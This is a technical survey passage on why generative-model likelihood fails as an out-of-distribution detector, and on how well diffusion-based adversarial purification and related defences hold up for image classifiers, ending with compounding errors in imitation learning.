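The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1. The distance is therefore about √3,072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The chance that a sample falls within 50 units of the centre is less than one in a trillion. Yet the log-density at the centre is 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), which makes the density about 10^667 times higher. Samples almost never fall near the centre because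 the region around it has so little volume.

The difference of 1,536 nats is 0.72 bits per dimension, which is not far from the gap between photographs and house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that something similar happens in image models. They judge an input by whether it belongs to the typical set, which consists of the inputs x for which

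|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where the entropy H is the average of −log p(x) over samples from the distribution. For the Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell about 55.4 units from the centre. The centre misses it by 1,536 nats. An input can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high.

Their typicality test examines a batch of images at once:

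1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Compute the same average over the batch.
3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than they do for 99% of batches resampled from ordinary held-out images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, and it wrongly flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. A standard t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about as well, flagging 44% of pairs, so the benefit comes mainly from also rejecting likelihoods that are too high.

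The test fails when images from outside the training distribution have likelihoods typical of the training data. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothes assigned pictures of letters nearly the same range of likelihoods as clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average likelihood closer to that of the training faces than new faces did, so no threshold could have rejected the photographs and accepted the new faces.

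The Gaussian shows why this can happen. The point whose first value is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 values are zero has the log-density of a typical sample, so it passes the test. But the chance that any of a sample's values is that large is less than one in 10^660. The test measures only a point's distance from the centre, not its position on the shell.

### Complexity and entropy

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared likelihoods across a dozen image collections. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihoods to single-colour images and the lowest to random static. In a controlled experiment, the researchers averaged static over square blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, with the largest block turning the whole image one colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

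An image's complexity can be measured by the size of its file after lossless compression, for example in the PNG format. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. File size alone gave almost the same results as the trained model's likelihood when used to detect images from other datasets, even though a PNG compressor isn't trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the variation in likelihood between these images therefore reflects how much pixel detail they contain.

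Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard identity. If Q is the distribution of the images under test and P is the model, then

average of −log P(x) over Q = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P).

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy H(Q) is the average number of bits per image needed to encode images from Q using a perfect model of Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), is the average number of extra bits needed when using P, which models a different distribution. Only the divergence measures how much the images differ from what P models, but the likelihood depends on both the divergence and the entropy.

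The figures for Glow show the relative size of the two effects. House numbers take 2.057 bits per dimension under a model trained on them and 2.389 under the model trained on photographs, so using the wrong model costs 0.332 bits. Photographs take 3.464 bits even under their own model, 1.407 more than house numbers take under theirs. The difference in complexity is about four times the cost of the mismatch. (These are estimates, because no Glow is a perfect model of its training distribution.)

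But entropy cannot be the whole explanation. If CIFAR-10's distribution never produces a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and conclude that the models' imperfect fit may be part of the problem.

### High density with little probability

A model can make this error with almost no effect on its training score. Suppose it assigns one millionth of its probability to house numbers and distributes that share as well as the Glow trained on house numbers does. Encoding a house number then takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, more bits than under that Glow. This adds less than 0.01 bits per dimension, for a total of about 2.06, still far below the 3.46 for photographs. Reserving that share adds about 0.0000014 bits to the encoding of each photograph. The model would generate a house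 number once in a million samples and still give house numbers a far higher likelihood than photographs. The mass argument therefore applies to generative models too, because training hardly constrains their density in regions of low probability.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that this happens where foreign data have a lower intrinsic dimension than the training data. They illustrate it in three dimensions, with a model that puts nearly all its probability on a flat disc and a tiny share δ on a thin rod far away. The disc has width σ in two directions and thickness ε in the third, while the rod has length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two. The density at the rod's centre divided by the density at the disc's centre is about

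δσ / ε.

If δ is one in a million, σ is 1 and ε is one in ten million, the density is ten times higher on the rod, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. The rod's extra thin direction makes its volume so small that it contains very little probability despite its high density. This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the foreign data had a higher dimension than the training data, a high density would cover a large volume, and the model would often generate such images.

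Their explanation does not by itself show why the misplaced density should fall on images of house numbers in particular. To explain this, they rely on earlier findings that flows mainly learn relations between neighbouring pixels, which very different images can share. They suspect that other models do the same.

Kamkari and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the model's intrinsic dimension around it is low. For flows, they estimate that dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the input noise noticeably changes the image. For diffusion models, they adapt Stanczuk and colleagues' method. They report the AUC for separating foreign images from familiar ones, where 50% is no better than guessing and a value near zero means the score ranks images backwards.

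For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUC rose from 6.3% with likelihood alone to 93.6%, and for a diffusion model it rose from 6.4% to 94.4%. When the flow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, where likelihood already worked, its AUC stayed at 98.7%. Faces were harder to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUC of about 65% for both kinds of model. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which a user without examples of the foreign images would not know.

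Direct searches for high density have also found images that models rarely generate. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, devised a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards the images to which it assigns the highest density. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, although the training data contained no such images and ordinary samplers did not produce them.

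### Dependence on how the data are encoded

Even a perfect density has a further problem, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Its values depend on the units and coordinates that describe the data. If a smooth, reversible function f turns x into z = f(x), the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f spreads points apart, density falls, and where f pushes them together, density rises. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Three ways of recording the same quantity give these densities:

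| Recorded value | Density where x = 0.1 | Density where x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

In the first encoding, 0.9 looks nine times as plausible as 0.1, but in the last, 0.1 looks 81 times as plausible as 0.9, even though the events and their probabilities are the same. In the middle encoding, every point has the same density, so the typicality test would accept everything. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar transformation exists in many dimensions, and that a suitable encoding can give each point any chosen density.

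The centre of the Gaussian also stops being the point of highest density under a change of coordinates. If we describe points by their distance r from the centre and a set of angles instead of the 3,072 original coordinates, the density of r is proportional to r^3071 · exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the centre and highest at about r = 55.4.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anyone who detects anomalies by density relies on unstated assumptions about the encoding and should state them. Their argument concerns continuous densities, but the probability of an exact digital image does not change when a reversible program stores it in another format. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns probabilities to exact pixel values, and it also gave higher probabilities to house numbers. The encoding therefore cannot be the only cause of the paradox.

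### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares two models of the same image:

log P(x) − log R(x),

where P is the model trained on the familiar data and R is a reference model of a broader range of images. A low value is suspicious. The ratio helps with two of these problems. Recoding the data divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The entropy cancels too, because the average ratio over foreign images from Q is

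KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P),

and H(Q) has dropped out. What remains is how much better or worse the specialised model describes the images than the reference does.

Earlier researchers trained the reference model on randomly altered copies of the familiar data, and others used tens of millions of unrelated images. Serrà and colleagues use a compression program, since a compressed file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). Their score is the number of bits an image takes under the trained model minus the number it takes when compressed, and a higher score is more suspicious. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 when compressed, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.7. The scores are −1.0 and −0.3. The house number takes fewer bits than the photograph under the model, but only slightly fewer than its simplicity would suggest, so it looks more suspicious.

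With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. It helped less when images from outside the training set resembled the training photographs. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, Glow's AUC rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, and a newer version of PixelCNN reached only 53.5% with the correction.

A ratio can also spoil a detector that works. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared several scores using the same type of flow. The table shows the AUC for four of their ten pairs, with the training collection named first:

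| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / faces | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Typicality (entropy) | 88.7% | 36.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 99.1% | 34.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 96.4% | 8.7% |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Feature similarity alone | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

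The ratio and the complexity correction make detection work on the first pair but fail on the last. Results also vary widely between studies. Kamkari and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 29.9% for a likelihood ratio on the first pair and 30.2% on the third. A ratio is only as good as its reference model, and choosing that model amounts to guessing what the foreign images will look like.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, argue that a new detector should at least match plain likelihood on the pairs where likelihood already works, and find that most proposals do not do so consistently. They also regard the ultimate cause of the paradox as unresolved, though the explanations above are largely compatible. Differences in complexity explain most of the scores, and training does not correct them because misplaced density barely raises the training loss.

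### Recent detectors and classifier features

The methods in the last two rows of the table use knowledge that the other methods lack. Kim and Yoon take a classifier trained on ImageNet and compare its internal features for each test image with those for the training images. They then add noise to the test image, adding more if the closest match is poor, and compute the likelihood of the noisy image. This gives excellent detection, but feature similarity alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs.

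In another version, Kim and Yoon discarded the test image and gave the flow only the noise, and detection was about as good. The likelihood in that version measures only how much noise there is, and all the information about foreignness comes from the classifier's features. Likelihood did help in other tests. When they replaced the similarity values with much less informative artificial ones, adding likelihood raised the AUC from about 76% to between 78% and 82%. With real similarity values, their method also matched or beat similarity alone on handwritten digits with corruptions that clearly changed the images' entropy. Similarity alone did better on geometric changes, which largely preserve entropy.

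A more promising approach is to model the features themselves. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They then trained diffusion models on the features that a pretrained network (the encoder) extracts from ImageNet images, and tested them on four other image datasets.

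With the best encoder, a transformer image classifier, the likelihood reached an average AUC of 96.35% when it used the predicted classes. The best competing detector, ViM, which combines the classifier's features with its class scores, reached 96.23%. Without class information, the likelihood reached 95.18%, compared with 92.93% for the next best method. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures, the best version of the likelihood still accepted 17% of pictures from outside ImageNet.

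The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. On features from BiT, a convolutional classifier, the likelihood with class information fell to 82.8%, against 90.9% for ViM. On features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, likelihood scored about the same as a simple nearest-neighbour method (93.2% and 93.1%). So by using a classifier's features, the best feature likelihoods now match detectors that use those features directly. Ding and colleagues tested natural pictures and did not test attacks. Carlini and Wagner defeated a detector based on density in a classifier's features, which is a reason to doubt that the approach would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

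Better density models do not always make better detectors. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows match or, more often, outperform fully trained ones at detection when a layer-by-layer score replaces the likelihood. Ding and colleagues found the opposite in feature space, where models that fitted the familiar features more accurately also detected foreign ones better. This suggests that extra accuracy in pixel space comes largely from modelling fine detail that has little to do with an image's content.

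Most of the fixes also discard much of what a generative model has learned. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce the model to one or a few numbers. Its method instead keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model, but it tests batches rather than single inputs.

### Why likelihood works on perturbed images

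The same kind of model that gives images of house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs gives noisy photographs very low likelihoods. Complexity explains both results. Images of house numbers are smoother than photographs, so they take fewer bits to encode. Noise adds detail that no model can predict, so noisy photographs take more bits.

Kim and Yoon showed the transition between the two cases by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. With very little noise, the house numbers still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as usual. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the AUC for detecting the house numbers as outliers quickly approached 100%.

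A simple calculation predicts roughly this point. A standard deviation of 0.01 is about 2.6 colour levels, and Gaussian noise of that size has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per value. As with the noisy images in *PixelDefend*, no model can average fewer bits than this on the noisy images. The noise therefore raises house numbers from 2.39 bits per value to about the 3.46 of CIFAR-10 photographs, and any more noise raises them above that.

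Ordinary adversarial attacks are not random, but like random noise they add fine patterns that neighbouring pixels do not predict. This is probably why *PixelDefend* found low likelihoods for attacked images. If so, its measurements are better evidence that the attacks added detail than that the changed images no longer belong with the training data. An attacker who knows that a filter uses likelihood could try to offset the added detail by smoothing the image slightly or fading it towards grey.

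### What a plausibility score would need

A raw pixel likelihood is a poor measure of plausibility. Among pictures of roads, it would tend to be higher for an empty grey scene than for a busy street, however common busy streets are. If a search for failures used it to penalise unlikely images, it would steer the search towards simple images and could discard realistic ones because they contain a lot of detail.

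A likelihood ratio is a better starting point if the reference model covers the kinds of implausible input the search is likely to produce. The encoding should also describe what matters to the system. For a driving test, this might be the positions and speeds of vehicles instead of pixels. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) finds that the paradox is rare in tabular data, which is encouraging for such descriptions. But density still depends on how the data are expressed. Recording a car's braking distance instead of its speed can change which of two scenarios looks more plausible, so testers should check whether reasonable changes of this kind change their ranking.

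The score also needs testing on inputs from outside the training distribution that are simpler than the training data, more complex, and about equally complex, because success on noise alone is weak evidence that it works. The score should have an upper limit as well as a lower one, because an optimiser rewarded for high likelihood may find the equivalent of a single-colour image or one of Karczewski and colleagues' cartoons.

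The most direct way to check a model's probabilities is to compare them with counts. If a model gives a region a probability of 1%, about 100 of 10,000 held-out inputs should fall in it. Testers can check common regions this way, but for a region with a probability of one in a million, they would need several million held-out inputs to see even a few cases. The check is therefore hardest for the rare inputs whose plausibility is most in doubt.

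## Does moving an input back towards the data restore accuracy?

If a classifier gets adversarial examples wrong because they are unlikely, making them likely again should restore the right label. Purification tries to do this by using a generative model to make each input more typical of the training data before an ordinary classifier labels it.

### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues built the PixelDefend defence on the same PixelCNN with which they had measured the likelihood of attacked images. Ideally it would find the most probable image within a set distance of the input. Nobody can compute that image exactly, and when they tried a standard gradient method, it usually made the images less probable. PixelDefend instead works through the image one colour value at a time:

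1. Start with a copy of the input, at the first value of the top row.
2. For the current value x, allow every whole number from x − 16 to x + 16 that lies between 0 and 255.
3. Use the PixelCNN to compute the probability of each possible value, given the values already purified.
4. Replace x with the most probable allowed value and go on to the next one.

The limit of 16 used for CIFAR-10 is twice the size of the usual attack. A much larger limit would turn every input into the most probable image, which is probably close to a single colour. Purified images were more probable than attacked ones but less probable than clean ones.

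At an attack size of 8/255, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. With PixelDefend in front of it, the same network kept 46% accuracy, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 85%. Song and colleagues' headline figure of 70% comes from a different system, which combined a network adversarially trained with the one-step attack and a version of PixelDefend that left images unchanged if they were already probable enough. They set that threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks. The best defence without PixelDefend kept 32%.

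All of these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradient vanished as it passed back through the purification steps. After ten hours, their attack had produced 100 images identical to the originals, and they concluded that effective attacks were hard to find.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided the vanishing gradient with an approximation. A purified image g(x) looks much like x, so a small change to x should change g(x) by about the same amount. Their attack runs the real purifier to get g(x), computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to x as if the purifier did nothing:

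gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. The attack cut accuracy from 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues did not repeat the set-up behind the 70% figure. They combined PixelDefend with a network trained against many-step attacks, and found the combination no more robust than that network alone, which kept 47% accuracy.

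Attacks that defeat a purifier are consistent with the off-manifold view, because a purifier is a learned system too. An attacker can search for inputs that the purifier fails to move back to the data, or that it moves to data of the wrong class.

Their result on another defence, Defense-GAN, is a more direct objection. Defense-GAN replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images within the model's range that looked like the original digit but were still misclassified. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged. The actual defence searches imprecisely and changes them, so the researchers needed a different attack, which succeeded 45% of the time. However, the generative model only approximates real digits, so the misclassified images may not lie on the true data manifold.

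### Adding noise and removing it

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. The best known, DiffPure, first mixes the input x with random noise z:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theoretical argument for moving an input back towards the data. Adding more noise to attacked and clean images makes their distributions more alike. With enough noise, a well-trained diffusion model should therefore turn both into typical images. But the theorem does not guarantee that an image keeps its class, and with too much noise the model can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

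Noise at practical levels does not hide the attack by itself. Suppose an attack changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8 colour levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40 levels, roughly what DiffPure adds. The attack moves the image 443 levels in one direction, while the noise typically moves it only about 40 in that direction. Someone who knew the original image and the attack could almost always tell the noisy attacked image from the noisy original. DiffPure therefore depends on the denoising steps to remove the attack.

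### Why the first figures were too high

The DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Its test used approximate gradients because exact ones seemed to need too much memory. The usual way to compute a gradient stores every intermediate result. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five denoising steps of a model for 256 × 256 images can take up to 25 gigabytes of memory, and a purifier may use a hundred steps or more.

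Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem. It saves only the image and the noise at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. The gradient is exact, but this requires extra computation.

DiffPure's randomness is a separate difficulty for attackers. It draws fresh noise on every run, so a change to the input that causes a misclassification on one run may fail on the next. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many runs.

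With better gradients, several groups got similar results for DiffPure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by Lee and Kim, reported a robust accuracy of 46.84%, and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found 45.69% in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. When they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each image, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, but robust accuracy fell to 42.75%. Robust accuracy may have fallen because averaging removes most of the randomness from each prediction, and some of that randomness had helped the defence under attack.

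Du and colleagues also tested a purifier that follows the density more directly. It uses an energy-based model, which gives probable images low energy, and repeatedly moves the input towards lower energy while adding a little noise. Its robust accuracy was only 6% to 8%.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) questions whether AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, is reliable for diffusion purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of these purifiers.

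In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used DiffHammer, an attack that looks for purification runs that are easy to exploit, and submitted each attacked image ten times. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for four purifiers. The deterministic version of FlowPure, their own method, learns to map attacked images straight to clean ones.

| Purifier | Unaltered images | Attack on classifier only | Attack on whole system | Whole system, correct all ten times |
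|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| FlowPure with noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 21.9% |
| Likelihood maximisation | 82.9% | 67.6% | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| FlowPure, deterministic | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Purification nearly always restores the correct label to adversarial examples made without knowledge of the purifier, as the off-manifold view predicts. But most of this benefit disappears when attackers know about the purifier.

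The last column is a strict test because an image counts as correct only if it is labeled correctly on all ten runs. DiffPure reaches only 73.7% on unaltered images, so part of its drop to 17.7% comes from its own randomness. The test is still useful because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

Approximate gradients can also make a purifier that uses no randomness look more robust than it is. The deterministic FlowPure in the table kept 13.3% accuracy against the approximation that defeated PixelDefend, but 1.2% against DiffHammer. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that its deterministic purifier is more robust than earlier ones, even if the attacker knows the random seed. But its tests of attacks on the whole system use the same approximation that defeated PixelDefend, so they are weak evidence.

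### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification does not move an attacked image closer to the original. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. They reject the usual explanation that purification recovers the clean image. A purified image could still return to a different part of the manifold.

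Most of the movement during purification comes from the purifier's own noise. Liu and Wei purified images scattered around an original at a distance of 1.00. The purified images ended up 0.24 from their common centre when the noise was held fixed, and 3.28 from it when the noise was fresh each time.

When the researchers attacked the purifier using the same noise as in the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They attribute the difference to randomness that hides useful gradients. Averaging gradients over many runs only partly overcame this, reducing the CIFAR-10 figure to 59.3%. The averaged attack pointed in a very different direction from the best attack for any particular run, with an average correlation of 0.17.

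This part of the robustness does make an attack less likely to succeed when the attacker has only one attempt and cannot predict the noise, but an attacker who can retry has a much better chance.

Compression explains most of what remains. The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 as the purifier added more noise, with the attacker knowing the noise:

| Noise steps | Differences shrink to | Robust accuracy |
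|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

At 100 steps, the purifier shrinks a change of 8 colour levels to about 1.8 levels, which is easier for the classifier to withstand. Liu and Wei predicted robust accuracy from the amount of shrinkage and the classifier's own tolerance. For three versions of the purifier, they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

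Their analysis of a simple case explains where the shrinkage comes from. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, a small step of size h up the slope of the log-density multiplies a difference between two inputs by

1 − h / (variance of the data in that direction).

With h = 0.001, a difference shrinks by 0.1% in a direction with variance 1, but by half in a direction with variance 0.002. Purification therefore removes differences mainly in the off-manifold directions, where the data hardly vary, so in this case it moves an input back towards the data by discarding information.

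Closeness to the data did not predict robustness well in Liu and Wei's experiments. They compared purified and clean images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how similar two sets of images are, based on features extracted by a neural network. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones on this measure, but the closest match did not consistently give the highest robust accuracy.

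### Realistic reconstructions

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested the role of realism using image compressors, which also discard information. One of the compressors, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. At high realism, it replaces lost detail with plausible invented detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. CRDR is deterministic, so random noise cannot explain its results.

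On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with changes of up to 4/255 and 400 attack steps, robust accuracy was 7.7% at low realism and 19.2% at high realism. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was also higher at high realism, 62.0% compared with 46.1%. Under attack, the system kept 31% of its unaltered-picture accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism, so high realism still had an advantage after adjusting for this difference, but a smaller one.

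Räber and colleagues checked whether high realism helped only by making gradients less useful to the attacker. The loss surface was about equally rough at both realism settings, and high realism still had an advantage against attacks that replaced the compressor's gradient with an approximation. JPEG, which discards information without trying to restore realistic detail, left a robust accuracy of only 0.3% under a 400-step attack of the same size.

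These results are fairly good evidence that discarding information is not enough and that natural-looking outputs help. But the classifier had trained on natural pictures, so unfamiliar compression artefacts may have lowered its accuracy. The two settings may also shrink attacks by different amounts. When Räber and colleagues put the realistic compressor in front of eleven already robust classifiers, it lowered the accuracy of all of them.

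### Comparison with adversarial training

The highest recent accuracy figures for purification come from Nguyen and colleagues. They add much more noise than DiffPure, and keep the picture recognisable by pulling the early denoising steps towards a random point a set distance from the input. The pull has to stop before denoising ends, because when it continued throughout, the process rebuilt the attack along with the picture and robust accuracy was close to zero.

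On 512 CIFAR-10 images, Nguyen and colleagues' purifier reached 60.0% accuracy under a many-step attack with averaged gradients, and it classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The purifier's 60.0% may fall under attacks designed specifically against it, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work.

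One purification paper reports 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255, and claims this is a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the adversarially trained models in its comparison are several years old, and AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of purifiers of this kind.

Purification doesn't require retraining the classifier and isn't tied to one type of attack. But Collaert and colleagues judge adversarial training to be more effective against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

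### A guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

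radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The formula matches Ford and colleagues' distance to a flat boundary, which uses the same normal-curve function Φ⁻¹, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

An ordinary classifier often misclassifies noisy images, which lowers p and shrinks the radius. Denoised smoothing therefore cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. Liu and Wei credit Carlini and colleagues with showing that a diffusion model can serve as the denoiser and give useful guarantees.

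A larger guaranteed radius requires more noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. For CIFAR-10, this covers changes of up to about 2.7 colour levels in every value at once. Covering the usual 8 levels at the same p would require a σ of about 0.75, or 191 colour levels, which would obscure most of the content of most pictures.

It also takes a lot of computation, because p has to be estimated by sampling and every noisy copy has to be run through the denoiser and the classifier. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ.

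The guarantee is that the label will not change, but the label can still be wrong. The proof requires only that most noisy copies get the same label, so the denoised images need not lie on the data manifold. Denoising helps because it makes the labels more consistent.

### Generative classifiers

A generative model can also classify images itself. A generative classifier computes how likely the image is under each class, multiplies this by how common the class is, and picks the class with the highest result. Liu and Wei note that researchers have used diffusion models this way as robust classifiers.

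A model can estimate the likelihood of whole images well and still classify them badly. A CIFAR-10 image takes thousands of bits to describe, but choosing one of ten equally common classes takes only 3.3 bits, so a tiny relative error in the likelihoods can change the label. This may be partly why Goodfellow and colleagues' generative model did so badly on attacked digits. Diffusion models also need long, random computations to estimate likelihoods, so classifiers that use these likelihoods are hard to evaluate for the same reasons as purifiers.

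### Separating the explanations

Most of the robustness that earlier tests measured in DiffPure came from randomness. In Liu and Wei's experiment, an attacker who knew the noise reduced the defence's accuracy by 36 percentage points more than one who averaged gradients. The remaining gain seems to come from removing variation that is rare in natural images. Raising an input's likelihood is not enough, since likelihood maximisation and the energy-based purifier were among the weakest methods. This fits the finding that likelihood in pixel space mostly reflects how simple an image is.

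A better experiment would compare purifiers that shrink small differences by the same amount but differ in how natural their output images are. The purifiers should all be deterministic, to rule out any effect of randomness, and each should have its own classifier trained on its outputs, so that no classifier faces unfamiliar artefacts. If the purifiers with more natural outputs were still more robust under exact-gradient attacks, naturalness itself would matter. If not, shrinkage and familiarity would be enough to explain the gain.

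Artificial images would allow an even more direct test, because the purifier could move each input to the nearest point on the manifold. For the letters that Stutz and colleagues generated, the point nearest to an attacked image was almost always the original image, so this purifier should undo nearly all ordinary attacks. An attacker who knew about the purifier would have to rely on errors on the manifold, which became rarer as the training set grew. If such a system still failed often, that would be strong evidence against the off-manifold view.

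## Unlikely states in planning and control

Unlike a classifier, a controller (such as a program that steers a car or moves a robot arm) affects its own next input, because each action changes the state of the world that its sensors measure. A small mistake can therefore lead to a state that was rare in training, where further mistakes are more likely. A controller that plans by searching can also choose an action because its predictions wrongly rate that action highly.

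### Compounding errors in imitation

In imitation learning, a system learns a policy (a rule that maps each state to an action) from records of an expert's behaviour. The simplest method trains the policy to predict the expert's action in the states that the expert visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a low error rate on those states guarantees little. If the policy errs there with probability ε, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

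extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε.

In some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

Suppose a steering policy has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and the expert's records contain no examples of getting back onto it. In the worst case the car never gets back, and every later step counts as a mistake. A 100-step drive then contains 4.9 mistakes on average, and a 200-step drive contains 18.8, almost four times as many. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

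The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one policy has an extra cost of at most about uTε, which grows only linearly with T if u stays fixed. ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected in all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert driver can steer back from the edge of the road within three steps, u is about 3. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one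 for plain imitation.

Low density explains these failures better than it explains adversarial examples. The policy fails in states missing from the training data, and collecting data in those states reduces the failures.

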